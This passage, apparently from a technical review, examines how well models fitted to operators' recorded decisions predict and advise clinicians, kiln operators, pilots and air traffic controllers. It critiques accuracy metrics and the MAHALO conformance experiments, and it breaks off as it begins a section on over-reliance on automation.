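
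A simulator can also improve a plain clone by rejecting harmful proposals, such as the coupling at Landesbergen, before anyone carries them out.

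## Tests of how closely models match operators' recorded decisions

In tests, models fitted to people's decisions about aircraft have correctly predicted most of their later decisions. But these tests involved few people, and some of the highest scores are not far above what a program would get by always giving the most common answer. A high score also doesn't mean that the decisions were good. Psychologists could check whether decisions were good as early as 1970, because they had a record of the right answers.

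### Models of clinicians

In *Man Versus Model of Man*, Goldberg (1970) reanalysed the ratings of 29 clinical psychologists. Each had used the personality-test results of 861 psychiatric patients to rate how psychotic, rather than neurotic, each patient seemed. To model a psychologist, Goldberg looked for the weighted sum of 11 test scores that came closest to that psychologist's ratings. He used the patients' real diagnoses only afterwards, to measure how well the psychologist's ratings and the model's ratings each correlated with them.

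The model did better than its own psychologist in 25 of the 29 cases. When Goldberg fitted the models on half of the patients and scored them on the other half, they won just as often. With only a tenth of the patients for fitting, they still won 72% of the comparisons. The gains were small, however:

| | Correlation with diagnoses |
|---|---|
| Best weighted sum, fitted to the diagnoses themselves | 0.46 |
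| Average of all 29 psychologists' ratings | 0.35 |
| Model of that average | 0.33 |
| Typical model of one psychologist | 0.31 |
| Typical psychologist | 0.28 |

This is judgmental bootstrapping at work: a model leaves out the lapses of a tired or distracted psychologist. But a model also loses something, because a weighted sum can't represent a judgement such as "this score matters only if that one is high". Goldberg set the gain against the loss in one formula:

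model's advantage = G × Rₑ × (1 − Rₛ) − C × √(1 − Rₑ²) × √(1 − Rₛ²)

Here Rₛ is how well a weighted sum predicts the psychologist's ratings (0.77 on average), and Rₑ is how well another weighted sum predicts the diagnoses (0.46). G is the correlation between the two sums' predictions (0.68). C is the correlation between what the sums leave unexplained in the ratings and in the diagnoses (0.08), so it shows whether psychologists had good reasons for departing from their weighted sum. With these averages, the first term is about 0.07 and the second about 0.05, so the departures contained some insight but more noise.

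Averaging the ratings of all 29 psychologists worked better than modelling a typical psychologist. Modelling the average did not improve the results further, presumably because averaging had already removed most of the noise. Goldberg points out that asking everyone about every case is very inefficient. A control room would rarely have time to do it.

Goldberg also quotes Cronbach and Gleser's warning that a model will reproduce any misconception its judges share. How well a weighted sum predicted a psychologist's judgments was unrelated to how accurate that psychologist was, so an engineer cannot find the best person to copy by looking for the most predictable one.

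Later research has mostly confirmed the effect. Hardy, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving out-of-population prediction*, describe earlier gains as consistent but modest. They asked 1,440 people in the United States to estimate monthly high temperatures in cities around the world, and found that models fitted to the estimates improved accuracy. The improvement was greatest for cities in the southern hemisphere, where participants had to allow for reversed seasons. In all this work, however, a wrong judgement, such as a misdiagnosis, has no effect on the next case, whereas a wrong control action alters the next state of the plant.

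### Controllers built from operators' rules

Cement makers were among the first to program operators' rules into a computer. Engineers had tried to control rotary kilns with mathematical models, but the results were disappointing and led to no commercial system, according to a patent titled *Method of controlling a rotary kiln during start-up*. From the mid-1970s, the Danish company F. L. Smidth instead wrote down kiln operators' experience as rules with everyday terms such as "low" and "slightly".

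The computer handled such terms with fuzzy logic, in which a statement can be partly true. A kiln might count as 70% "cool" and 30% "normal", and the controller would blend the actions for the two states. Skjøth (1984), of the Oregon Portland Cement Company, describes such a controller on a kiln that made 1,500 tons a day. Decisions became more consistent and depended less on the individual operator's philosophy, and the kiln fluctuated less. This resembles the gain in Goldberg's study, but here the process itself improved.

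These rules came from what operators knew and could put into words. Lee (1990), in *Fuzzy Logic in Control Systems*, gives the operating manual of a cement kiln as a typical source and mentions questionnaires for operators as another. Lee also describes a method by Takagi and Sugeno that works from operators' recorded actions. Applied to a kiln, it would produce rules of this form:

if the kiln is cool and oxygen is high, then change in fuel = a + b × temperature + c × oxygen

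A computer uses weighted regression to find a, b and c for each rule, so that the controller's output matches the operator's actions as closely as possible. This is in effect behavioural cloning with a small set of readable rules. Takagi and Sugeno (1985), in *Fuzzy identification of systems and its applications to modeling and control*, applied their technique to a water-cleaning process and a steel converter. Lee reports that Sugeno also used it to steer a model car round a sharp double bend and park it in a garage. Engineers still had to choose the variables and the boundaries between terms like "cool" and "normal" by trial and error.

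Other engineers built controllers that predicted the result of each command before choosing one, using rules drawn from skilled drivers' experience. One rule for trains was to leave the control lever where it was if that would stop the train in the permitted zone. Lee reports tests in which such systems ran trains and cranes as skilfully as an experienced operator. This result concerns how well the trains and cranes ran, and a controller could achieve it without making the same moves as the operator.

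### One model for each air traffic controller

van Rooijen, Ellerbroek and colleagues (2020), in *Toward individual-sensitive automation for air traffic control using convolutional neural networks*, tested whether a network could learn how a particular person keeps aircraft apart. An earlier proof of concept, *Building Strategic Conformal Automation for Air Traffic Control Using Machine Learning* (2018), had shown that software could learn people's strategies from demonstrations and apply them to similar conflicts. The new experiment at Delft University of Technology used busier traffic, in a simulated sector modelled on one near Amsterdam.

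The participants were 12 university staff and students. Some had only taken part in earlier experiments, while others had attended a five-day course in air traffic control. Each completed four 20-minute runs. All aircraft flew at the same altitude, and participants could change an aircraft's heading or speed or send it directly to its exit point.

The networks received a diagram instead of the radar picture. It showed the headings and speeds available to a single aircraft, with shaded areas for those that would bring it too close to another. Every time a participant gave a command, the computer stored it with the diagram. For each person, three networks were trained to predict the command's type, its direction (such as left or right) and its size. The team used the first three runs for training and validation, and the fourth for the final test.

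The team used the Matthews correlation coefficient instead of plain accuracy, because a network can score well on accuracy by always guessing a person's most common command. The coefficient is 0 for such a network and 1 for perfect prediction. The average scores were 0.76 for direction, 0.64 for size and 0.52 for type.

The baseline was a set of general models trained on random samples of all participants' commands. The individual models scored 0.08 higher on average. One participant's models averaged 0.72 on that person's own commands and 0.37 on other people's, which is good evidence of a personal style. For two participants, however, the individual models only matched the general ones or did worse. The general models had no more training examples than the individual ones, which makes the comparison a fair test of whether people differ. But a control room could train a general model on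 the commands of its whole staff, and the extra data might make up for the loss of personal detail.

The networks predicted consistent people better, with a correlation of 0.75 between consistency and score. For type and direction, though, the researchers defined consistency as the share of a person's commands that matched their most common one. Someone who turned nearly every aircraft to the right would count as consistent even if the situations had little in common, and would be easy to predict for the same reason.

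The test was also easier than real work in two ways. Each person met the same two traffic scenarios twice, so the fourth run repeated traffic from an earlier one. And because the computer stored a diagram only when a participant acted, the networks were never tested on choosing which aircraft needed a command, or when. In another way the test was harder than necessary, because the diagram showed only the present moment. Some participants planned several steps ahead and would briefly point an aircraft towards a distant conflict to solve a nearby one, but the diagram did not show these plans. The team did not show anyone the networks' proposals, so the scores don't measure whether controllers would accept them. Other simulator experiments have studied that question.

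### Pilots' decisions to land

The Cognitive Shadow, which displays a message when a person's choice differs from the predicted one, dates back to *Cognitive shadow* (Lafond, Tremblay and Banbury, 2013). The current version, from Thales Research and Technology Canada, trains seven kinds of model on the same decisions, including logistic regression, decision trees and neural networks, and can then use whichever predicts best. There is some evidence for using models other than the weighted sums of Goldberg's day. Lafond, Roberge-Valliere and colleagues (2015) found that decision trees predicted people's choices in a simulated naval air-defence task better than a linear model did (*Linear Versus Non-Linear Policy Capturing in a Dynamic Classification Task*).

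Several tests of the system concern unstable approaches, in which an aircraft about to land is well off its proper path or speed. The pilot can continue or "go around" (break off the landing and try again). Marois, Lafond and colleagues (2023), in *Policy Capturing to Support Pilot Decision-Making*, showed pilots simulated cases and asked whether they would continue or go around. Models of individual pilots correctly predicted decisions about 89% of the time, and a model of the group did so 100% of the time.

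Those figures came from three pilots, who read the details of each case from a list (Salvan, Marois and colleagues, 2022, *Pilots' decision-making during unstabilized approaches*). The two percentages also measure different things. The group model had to predict the majority's decision, and a majority vote removes individual lapses, much as averaging did for the psychologists. So the 100% shows that the pilots' shared pattern was easy to predict, not that the group model would predict a particular pilot better than that pilot's own model.

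Salvan and colleagues ran a follow-up with four pilots, who had 18.8 years of experience on average. The model received 21 inputs, such as wind, speed, engine power and deviation from the correct path, and pilots saw some of these on a realistic flight display. After learning from 50 decisions by each pilot, the model correctly predicted the majority's decision in 29 of 30 new cases (96.7%).

In 27 of those cases, however, the majority chose to land, so a program that always answered "land" would have scored 90%. The model's one error was among the three go-arounds. Its score on the coefficient that the Delft team used works out at 0.80. A second missed go-around would have lowered its accuracy only to 93.3%, but its coefficient to 0.56. With only three go-arounds in the test, both the accuracy and the coefficient give little evidence of how the model would handle another.

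The standard of correctness, the majority's decision, was also weak. The pilots agreed with each other only moderately, with a kappa of 0.42 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement. In the one case that ended in a tie, the researchers took the system's prediction as the right answer. After pilots saw the system's messages, their decisions matched the majority's about three percentage points more often. This shows that the pilots agreed more, but nobody had established that the majority was right.

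In *Integration of Policy Capturing for Online Support of Pilot Decisions*, Ramon Alaman, Marois and colleagues moved the task into a flight simulator. Four pilots flew unstable approaches, and the experimenter paused each flight at 1,000 feet, and again at 500 feet if the pilot had continued, to ask for a decision. This produced 63 usable decisions. The seven kinds of model scored between 58.7% and 99.8%. Always giving the more common answer would have scored 57%, so the weakest model was barely better than that.

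The researchers warn that the model may have fitted this small sample too closely, but there are other reasons to be cautious about the 99.8%. They tested each decision with a model trained on all the others, but they also used the test decisions to tune the models' settings. One approach could supply two decisions, so the training data could include a decision very similar to the one being tested. The experimenter had also asked the pilots to fly approaches that would lead to a given outcome, which must have made their decisions easier to predict. With 63 decisions, a single error would give 98.4%, so the 99.8% cannot be a simple percentage of correct predictions.

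### Asking people where they would change their minds

A model can learn a lot from cases in which a person almost chose differently. Ramon Alaman and colleagues tried to produce such cases in their weather-avoidance experiment with 44 students and university employees. Participants first made 130 ordinary choices between staying on course and three detours. In another 20 cases, they picked the best and second-best options, then changed one figure until they preferred the second. Suppose someone would rather fly to the left of a storm than over it, but would switch if flying over it used 200 kilograms less fuel. That answer shows how the person weighs fuel against distance from the storm much more precisely than the original choice.

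The researchers call the altered case an inverse counterfactual. All the models learned from participants' ordinary choices, and the models for half of the participants also learned from these altered cases. On 20 new cases, models trained with altered cases matched 59% of people's first choices, and models trained without them matched 72%. Random guessing among four options would match 25%.

Part of that gap came from differences between the people in each group. Everyone had produced altered cases, so the researchers could build both kinds of model for each person and compare them. The models averaged 63.6% with altered cases and 67.5% without, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.060). On this evidence, the technique didn't help and may have done some harm.

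It did seem to help people who made small changes. The larger the changes a person made, the less their model improved (a correlation of −0.34). This makes sense because a large change moves a case far past the point where the person would have switched. The researchers looked for this pattern only after the main result had disappointed them, so it needs a fresh test, perhaps with an interface that allows only small changes. The idea is still worth pursuing for control rooms, because asking dispatchers how much cheaper redispatching would have to be before they chose it would provide some of the information about their priorities that a log lacks.

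### Grid agents that imitate programs

In power-grid research, an "imitation" model may have copied a program rather than a person. De Jong and colleagues trained their network to copy two rule-based programs, without using any dispatcher's decisions. In its account of the AI4REALNET project up to September 2025, CORDIS reports that a "soft-label" imitation agent outperformed agents trained by deep reinforcement learning. CORDIS gives no score and doesn't state whether the agent copied people or a program that searched for good actions in a simulator.

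The soft labels suggest that a program produced them. An ordinary label gives one correct action for each state of the grid, while a soft label divides the credit among actions, for example 60% to one switching operation and 40% to another. A program can calculate these shares by trying every operation in a simulator. A dispatcher's log contains only the chosen operation, so engineers would need many decisions in nearly identical states to estimate the shares.

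Copying a program is much easier than copying a dispatcher, and comes close to the conditions under which Foster and colleagues proved that cloning works well. A program can also label as many states as the engineer wants. So the success of an agent trained to copy a program doesn't show that a model can learn dispatchers' strategies from their logs. The agent won't account for a worn breaker unless somebody has put the defect into the simulator, and dispatchers have no particular reason to find its proposals familiar. The AI4REALNET railway agents that CORDIS describes use reinforcement learning, so they are even further removed from dispatchers' records.

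### Why agreement is not quality

A model can score well by matching a bad habit. The Flight Safety Foundation found that pilots continued to land instead of going around in 97% of unstable approaches, and it considers this the leading cause of aircraft running off runways. A program that always predicted "land" would agree with pilots in 97% of these approaches, on a decision that safety experts want pilots to change. In shadowing mode, it would display a message only to the few pilots who went around.

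Percentages also count all errors equally, even though some are more dangerous than others. A pilot who follows a mistaken prediction to go around uses some extra fuel and time, but one who follows a mistaken prediction to land could have an accident. Researchers can at least report the two kinds of error separately, as Salvan and colleagues did, and include enough of the rare decisions to measure both.

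In other cases the score is too low. Suppose two aircraft are on crossing paths, and the controller turns one to pass behind the other. The model proposes slowing that aircraft instead, and the test counts this as an error even though it would have kept the two just as far apart. This may explain some of the low scores for type of command in the Delft experiment, since air traffic conflicts often have several sound solutions. To find out, researchers could run both commands in the simulator and compare the separation and the extra distance flown, or ask experienced controllers to rate the two without knowing which came from the model.

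A person's inconsistency also limits a model's score. If a controller who meets the same situation many times turns the aircraft left in 80% of cases and right in the rest, the best possible model always predicts left and is correct 80% of the time. The controller's own choices on two occasions would agree in only 68% of cases (0.8² + 0.2²). Researchers can estimate this limit by including some situations in a test twice, far enough apart that people don't remember their first answer.

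## Simulator experiments in which controllers receive advice modelled on their own decisions

Air traffic controllers in a simulator accepted advice more often when it repeated their own earlier solutions than when it repeated a colleague's, but they still rejected about a quarter of their own solutions. Later experiments only partly explain why, and in a larger European project controllers sometimes preferred advice that ignored their habits. The researchers meant all the advice to be safe, so the results show which advice controllers like to follow, not whether familiar advice leads to better decisions.

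### Replaying controllers' own solutions

Strategic conformance is the degree to which a system's solutions, and its apparent way of reaching them, match the operator's own. Researchers would ideally test whether it makes controllers more willing to take advice by using software that decides exactly as a given controller does, but nobody could guarantee such a match. *Strategic Conformance* (Westin, 2017) describes how a team that included Brian Hilburn and Clark Borst avoided this problem by replaying recordings of the controllers themselves.

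Sixteen controllers from the Shannon centre in Ireland took part. Most handled en-route traffic (aircraft at cruising height), and they had 2.5 years of experience on average. Each scenario lasted two minutes and contained one planned conflict, in which two aircraft would pass too close unless the controller acted. Controllers could change an aircraft's heading or speed but not its altitude. When they selected an aircraft, a ring around it showed which headings would lead to a conflict.

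In the first week, the controllers solved the conflicts without help. The researchers had made 16 scenarios out of four by rotating the map and renaming the exit points, so each controller met the same conflict four times. The team then spent two weeks turning the recorded solutions into advice. In the last week, the controllers worked through the scenarios again with what they believed was an automated adviser. Half of the advice repeated the controller's own solution to that conflict, and the other half came from a colleague who had solved it differently, for example by turning the other aircraft. Controllers had 15 seconds to accept or reject each proposal, and could enter their own solution if they rejected it. The researchers had told them that the advice would always resolve the conflict, though not necessarily in the best way. Afterwards, the controllers said they had not recognised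 any of the solutions as their own.

The team counted 512 pieces of advice, half of each kind:

| | Own solution | Colleague's solution |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 75.0% | 56.6% |
| Agreement (standard deviations from the average rating) | +0.23 | −0.23 |
| Average response time | 4.9 s | 5.9 s |

All three differences were statistically significant. Busy traffic influenced acceptance about as much as familiarity did, with controllers accepting 74.6% of advice in busy scenarios and 57.0% in quiet ones. They also seemed to distinguish less between their own and their colleagues' solutions in busy traffic. The gap in agreement between the two was 0.61 standard deviations in quiet traffic and 0.33 in busy traffic, although this change was not quite significant (p = 0.095). Westin suggests that controllers under time pressure did not fully assess the advice. That would do little harm in this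 experiment, where all of the advice worked, but it could do a lot of harm with a system that is sometimes wrong.

The researchers also varied what happened if a controller did nothing. The advice lapsed after 15 seconds under management by consent, whereas the simulator carried it out under management by exception. Which rule applied made no detectable difference, probably because controllers nearly always answered in time.

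Differences in the quality of the solutions could also explain the main result. Suppose 12 of the 16 controllers solve a conflict by turning aircraft A, and four by turning aircraft B. In the "own solution" condition, most controllers then receive the popular solution. In the other condition, the 12 can only receive the unpopular one, because a colleague's solution has to differ from their own. If turning B is a worse idea, controllers will reject it more often, and the researchers will record this as a preference for familiar advice. Westin acknowledges that the geometry of the conflicts favoured some solutions over others. Researchers could separate the two explanations by comparing how often controllers who had used a solution accepted it with how often other controllers accepted the same solution.

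### Why controllers rejected their own solutions

Controllers rejected 64 of the 256 pieces of advice based on their own solutions. They would presumably have rejected the same advice from a learned policy that predicted their recorded decisions perfectly, so high accuracy in predicting recorded decisions doesn't guarantee that operators will accept the advice.

*An Empirical Investigation Into Three Underlying Factors Affecting Automation Acceptance* (Westin, Borst and Hilburn, 2015) considered three possible causes: controllers might not always solve the same conflict the same way, they might distrust machines, or the display might not have shown them clearly enough why the advice made sense. Nine of the 14 Swedish participants were trainees. Each participant met one conflict four times, hidden among other scenarios. In this conflict, two aircraft approached each other at right angles at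 the same speed, so neither was the obvious one to move.

How consistent the participants were depends on how their solutions are described. In at least three of the four runs, seven participants turned their chosen aircraft behind the other one and four turned it in front, while three had no such preference. Their choice of aircraft was much less stable. *Air Traffic Controller Decision-Making Consistency and Consensus in Conflict Solution Performance* (Westin, Hilburn and Borst, 2015) reports that eight participants started with each aircraft twice, and only three started with the same one every time. These counts imply that, on average, two runs by the same person began with different aircraft about half the time. Timing also varied. For six participants, the earliest and latest interventions differed by 22 to 35 seconds.

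A replay of a controller's past decision copies the details that the controller does not decide consistently. For example, a controller who always routes one aircraft behind the other, but has no fixed habit about which one to turn, will often receive a replay that advises turning the aircraft they would now leave alone.

A rough calculation suggests that inconsistency probably explains many of the rejections, but perhaps not all. The Irish controllers rejected 43% of their colleagues' solutions. Suppose they treated a replay that no longer suited them like a colleague's solution, and accepted every other replay. Then 58% of the replays would have had to be unsuitable to produce a rejection rate of 25%. Among the Swedish participants, changes in the choice of aircraft alone would come close to that figure. But their conflict was designed to be symmetrical and the Irish ones were not, so the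 Irish controllers probably had steadier preferences. Westin and colleagues mention as a further reason for the rejections that some of the original advice was an average of a controller's solutions to a conflict, not an exact copy of one.

The test for bias against machines was inconclusive. Five experienced controllers received advice that the researchers attributed sometimes to another controller and sometimes to automation. They accepted 19 of the 20 proposals, which left almost no rejections to explain. Some admitted in a questionnaire that they had accepted advice they disagreed with, so acceptance does not always mean agreement. In the questionnaire, participants also slightly preferred the supposed human adviser, rating that adviser's solutions as safer and more like their own, although the solutions were the same under both labels. The supposed source of advice may therefore affect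 how familiar it feels to controllers.

The nine trainees who tested the display accepted 14 of 18 proposals based on their own solutions and 12 of 18 based on someone else's. The difference is in the same direction as the Irish result, but a gap of two acceptances could easily be chance. A display with more information about the other aircraft did not change how often the trainees accepted advice, though they found it easier to understand. They also tended to use speed changes more often with it. If that tendency is real, a policy learned from decisions made with an old display may no longer match operators' preferences once they get a new one.

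### MAHALO's three kinds of advice

The European project MAHALO, which ran until 2022, tried to replace recordings with machine learning. *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution*, by Westin, Borst and colleagues, reports the project's experiments with controllers in Italy and Sweden. The Italian controllers had an average of 21 years of experience and the Swedish controllers 16.5, far more than those at Shannon.

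Each controller first solved six conflict scenarios by hand, six times each. Four to six weeks later, the controllers supervised a simulated sector in which software did the routine work. When two aircraft were in conflict, the software proposed a new heading for one of them. The controller could accept the proposal, alter the heading slightly, turn the aircraft the other way or change its altitude. In Sweden, controllers could also reject the advice and move the other aircraft.

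The researchers compared personal advice based on the controller's own habits with group advice from a neural network trained on many controllers' solutions. They also built a third, optimised version, whose software used no controller's solutions and learned by trial and error to keep aircraft apart with as little detour as possible.

The team had intended to train a separate network for each controller, but 36 solutions per person were too few for the networks to work reliably. Instead, the researchers based the personal advice on regular patterns in each person's solutions, a method that Linköping University, one of the partners, calls "conventional data analysis". The personal advice therefore did not come from a learned model, although people often describe MAHALO as a test of personalised machine learning. The advice was also not very reliable, because it drew on only six solutions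 to each conflict and most controllers had varied their choice of aircraft, the direction of the turn or the distance between the aircraft.

Published accounts put the number of controllers at either 34 or 36. The group network for Italy was trained on 720 solutions, and the one for Sweden on 1,296 solutions from both countries. At 36 solutions per controller, that makes 20 controllers in Italy and 36 altogether. The remaining 16 would be the Swedish participants, and MAHALO's *SIM2B data collection completed* (2022) gives the same number. Westin and colleagues count 34 and excluded two because of faulty data, which left 18 in Italy and 14 in Sweden. The most likely explanation for the difference is that 36 people supplied recordings and two of them did not complete the sessions with advice.

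Each controller met two conflicts, one with the aircraft converging at an angle of 68 degrees and one at 134 degrees, under every combination of advice and display. Their agreement ratings followed no single pattern:

| | Higher agreement | Lower agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Italy, 68° | Optimised | Personal, group |
| Italy, 134° | No overall difference | No overall difference |
| Sweden, 68° | Personal, optimised | Group |
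| Sweden, 134° | Personal, group | Optimised |

Acceptance followed a similar pattern. In the Italian 68-degree conflict, controllers generally accepted the optimised advice unchanged and adjusted the other two kinds. In Sweden, they generally accepted the personal advice unchanged and often adjusted the optimised advice. Workload differed in only one of the four cases, the Italian 134-degree conflict, where it rose as the advice became less personal, although no two kinds of advice differed significantly. Response times differed only in the Swedish 68-degree conflict, where controllers responded faster to personal advice than to group advice.

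The researchers measured performance by how much controllers changed the distance at which the two aircraft would pass. In the Italian 68-degree conflict, the average change was 0.5 nautical miles for optimised advice and 1.6 for personal advice. In the Swedish one, it was 2.0 for optimised advice and 0.7 for personal advice. Large changes show that controllers disagreed with the advice, but not who was right. None of the seven measures compared the solutions themselves, for example by the extra distance flown.

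The Italian controllers preferred the optimised advice, but they also rated it as more similar to their own solutions than the personal advice was. Their preference is therefore probably not evidence against conformance. The personal advice had apparently failed to capture what they wanted, and the optimised advice had come closer by accident.

### Why separation distance mattered

The controllers seem to have wanted, above all, to keep a certain distance between the aircraft. The minimum for en-route traffic is normally five nautical miles, but controllers add a margin. A wider margin leaves room for a slow turn or an unexpected wind but makes the detour longer. In the manual sessions, controllers tended to fall into two groups according to how much separation they left.

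The optimised advice also differed between the countries, because the researchers had given the software different options. In Italy, it proposed a turn of about 15 degrees early in the scenario, and the aircraft would pass 6.6 or 7.7 miles apart, depending on the conflict. In Sweden, it came much later and aimed for a separation of about 10.5 miles. These differences may be the main reason why one group of controllers liked the advice more than the other.

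Westin and colleagues then divided the controllers in each country into two groups by how close their usual separation was to the optimised advice. In the Italian 134-degree conflict, when the display stated the intended distance, the median change to that distance was zero in the closer group and 2.6 miles in the other. The closer group also accepted the advice more readily.

This analysis came after the main results, and the groups had only seven or nine members. With seven measures, three displays and four conflicts, there were 84 possible comparisons, of which about four would reach significance by chance. Eleven did, and in ten of those the closer group responded more favourably. The measures overlap, so the 11 results are not independent, but the pattern is too regular to dismiss.

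The researchers also tested transparency, meaning how much the display reveals of the reasons for the advice. They expected controllers to respond better with more explanation, but found no overall effect. The simplest display showed only a line for the proposed heading, the second added a diagram of headings and speeds that would cause a conflict, and the third added text stating the intended separation. Controllers' own preferences for separation help to explain the result. A controller who likes to leave eight miles can't easily tell from a line that the aircraft will pass 10.5 miles apart, but can see the disagreement once the text gives the figure. Controllers whose preferences matched the software's advice tended to respond as well or better with more explanation, and the others often responded worse.

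That is a reasonable outcome if the purpose of an explanation is to help people judge advice. CORDIS's *Modern ATM via Human/Automation Learning Optimisation* similarly says that explanations ought to lower acceptance of poor advice. Explanations also take time to read. *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence in Air Traffic Management* (Cocchioni, Bonelli and colleagues, 2023) describes another project, ARTIMATION, in which 11 controllers and 10 students compared a solution shown without an explanation with two kinds of visual explanation. The controllers were less optimistic than the students that the explanations would improve performance, and participants considered them more useful for planning than for urgent decisions.

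### Familiar or optimal advice

Controllers have resisted earlier tools for solving conflicts. They may be unwilling to use a tool they don't yet trust, even though that trust may come only with use. Westin argues that advice in a controller's own style could make it easier to start using a tool. It could also save time, because the controller can recognise a good solution without working it out afresh. Where several solutions are safe and there is no agreed measure of which is best, following the controller's preference has little disadvantage.

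But Westin and colleagues concede that personal advice repeats the controller's habitual errors. A controller who regularly underestimates how much room a fast aircraft needs to turn may take the matching advice as confirmation, whereas a colleague who works differently might have noticed the mistake. Personal advice could also make teamwork harder. Controllers often work in pairs and hand traffic to each other, which is easier if they can anticipate each other's solutions, so training is meant to make their styles more alike.

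The evidence that controllers are more likely to accept familiar advice is stronger than the evidence that it speeds up their decisions. The best evidence on acceptance comes from the Irish experiment, where acceptance rose by 18 percentage points, although some of that gain may reflect the popularity of certain solutions. The 2015 follow-up was too small to confirm the result. MAHALO supports the narrower claim that controllers respond better to advice that leaves their preferred separation between aircraft. Controllers in the Irish experiment saved one second per decision, and in MAHALO response times differed in only one conflict out of four.

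None of these experiments tested the objection, because none deliberately replayed a controller's mistakes. How often the objection would matter depends on how many of a controller's errors are habits. Researchers could test it by selecting a poor solution from each controller's manual sessions and offering the controller either that solution or a colleague's better one. The Irish controllers accepted more than half of their colleagues' solutions, so there is some reason to hope they would take good advice in an unfamiliar style.

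In *Learning for Air Traffic Management*, Cocchioni, Bonelli and colleagues (2023) conclude from MAHALO that software should look for the best solution, not merely mimic controllers. It should adapt that solution to the individual where appropriate and explain any advice that goes against the controller's preference. They single out separation distance as a suitable setting to personalise. This seems the project's most promising idea, because a controller could enter a preferred distance instead of having it inferred from thousands of recorded decisions.

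In their 2015 paper, Westin and colleagues propose that a new tool should at first closely match the controller's own decisions, then move towards better solutions as trust grows, gradually becoming a trainer. None of the experiments described here tested this. It would need careful checks, because a controller used to accepting advice might not notice if the software began recommending worse solutions.

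Advice can also unintentionally change a controller's style. CORDIS points out that MAHALO's software always proposed turning one aircraft, although some controllers prefer to turn both slightly. Such advice may draw those controllers towards the software's method, and it gives them the extra task of comparing the proposal with their own plan.

Westin suspects that conformance matters mainly when a tool is new, but the sessions were too short to test this. Researchers would have to follow controllers for months to find out, and for at least as long to see whether people who keep receiving their own solutions stop considering others. The simulated traffic was also easier to handle than real traffic in some respects. In the Irish experiment, there was no wind, all the aircraft flew at one altitude, and controllers sent instructions by data link instead of talking to pilots. The software also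 did not learn from controllers' answers during the sessions, so the experiments tested only one half of mutual learning.

### Judging AI by the standards for trainees

Some recent work with controllers measures how well software handles traffic instead of how closely it matches a person. In *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control*, Carvell, Thomas and colleagues (2026) adapted the basic course that the British air traffic company NATS gives its trainees to test AI agents. An agent directs simulated traffic in three half-hour exercises it has not seen before. Instructors watch and write a report on each exercise, grading the agent's safety, planning and other skills on a four-point scale. A certified assessor makes the final judgement.

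The team tried the method on two prototypes. One follows rules its developers drew up from interviews with experts, and the other searches for efficient routes. Neither prototype copied an individual controller or advised one. To check whether instructors agreed with each other, the researchers had at least seven of them independently grade each of 19 recorded exercises, some performed by agents and some by human trainees.

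Carvell and colleagues note that the tools controllers use today warn of conflicts and predict flight paths, but do not suggest what to do. Before a tool that suggests solutions enters service, instructors could grade a controller's habitual solutions and the optimised alternatives without knowing which were which. This would show how much quality, if any, controllers give up when they follow advice in their own style, which the earlier experiments did not measure.

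## Experiments on over-reliance when a system proposes or acts

People who work with a reliable aid usually perform better and find the work easier. In several experiments, however, the more the aid had done for them, the worse they did when it failed. Most of those experiments used students and simple tasks. A study of licensed nuclear operators did not find this pattern, and researchers disagree about whether that study was a fair test.

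### Two kinds of error

Over-reliance means following a system, or failing to check it, when it is wrong. Psychologists call acting on wrong advice an error of commission, and overlooking a problem because the system didn't flag it an error of omission. Automation bias is a tendency to favour a system's suggestions over other evidence, and complacency is monitoring a system too little because it is usually right. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) reviews experiments on both and explains them together as problems of attention.

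The share of advice that operators accept reveals neither error. Suppose a model proposes remedies for 100 overloads, and 90 of its proposals are right:

| | Advice right | Advice wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Dispatcher accepts | 85 | 6 |
| Dispatcher rejects | 5 | 4 |

The dispatcher was justified in accepting the 85 correct proposals and rejecting four of the wrong ones. Accepting the other six wrong ones was over-reliance. Rejecting five correct ones was the opposite mistake, though it does no harm if the dispatcher's own remedy is as good. A colleague who accepted all 90 correct proposals and one wrong one would have the same 91% acceptance rate but a sixth of the errors of commission. Researchers can tell these dispatchers apart only if they include wrong advice in the test.

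To measure errors of omission, researchers also need to know what people would have noticed without the system. Suppose unaided dispatchers notice 80% of dangerous overloads, and a warning program flags 95%. Among the overloads that the program misses, dispatchers who use it notice only 40%, because they have stopped looking as carefully. The drop from 80% to 40% is over-reliance. Even so, they now catch 97% of all overloads, so they are right to use the program. If it flags a share r of the overloads, they catch

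r + 0.4 × (1 − r),

which is better than 80% as long as r is above two-thirds. This calculation treats all overloads as equally serious. A policy learned from an action log is probably weakest in rare emergencies, so the few problems it misses could matter more than the many it catches.

### Controllers with an imperfect conflict detector

Metzger and Parasuraman (2005), in *Automation in Future Air Traffic Management*, tested experienced air traffic controllers in a simulation of Free Flight, in which pilots keep their own distance from other aircraft and share decisions with controllers. An aid flagged conflicts several minutes ahead. In the first experiment, the aid was reliable, and controllers performed better and had a lower mental workload when using it.

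In the second experiment, the aid failed to flag a conflict near the end of a session, and considerably fewer controllers noticed it than when they worked without the aid. This is good evidence of errors of omission among professionals, because the comparison shows that controllers could find the conflict by themselves. But the evidence concerns only one conflict, and a single rare failure gives only one yes-or-no result per person.

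*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* reviews other work in which experience also failed to protect people. Both experts and novices made errors of omission and commission, and practice did not eliminate complacency. In one experiment, every pilot who received a false alert with an instruction to shut down an engine did so. The same pilots said in interviews that they would only reduce the engine's power to idle after such an alert. Asking operators how they would respond to wrong advice is therefore a poor substitute for observing how they respond when they receive it.

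The review found that complacency arises when people have several tasks at once and manual work competes with the automated task for their attention. Control rooms meet these conditions, and an operator who handles phone calls and alarms has good reason to spend less time on work that a program usually gets right.

### Taking over after a failure

When a system that makes decisions stops working, operators have to understand the situation before they can act. In *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (Endsley and Kiris, 1995), participants did a navigation task with an expert system, a program that applies stored rules to reach a decision. After the system failed, low situation awareness was associated with slower decisions.

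People who kept a larger part in the decisions lost less of their awareness. Endsley and Kiris thought the loss most likely came from a shift from active to passive processing. To remedy an overload, for example, a dispatcher must work out which lines have spare capacity. If a program deals with the overload instead, the dispatcher can watch the same screen without ever working that out, and has to do it from the beginning when the program stops.

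These effects appeared within an experiment, so they concern what people know about the current situation, not loss of skill over months or years.

### What 18 experiments show together

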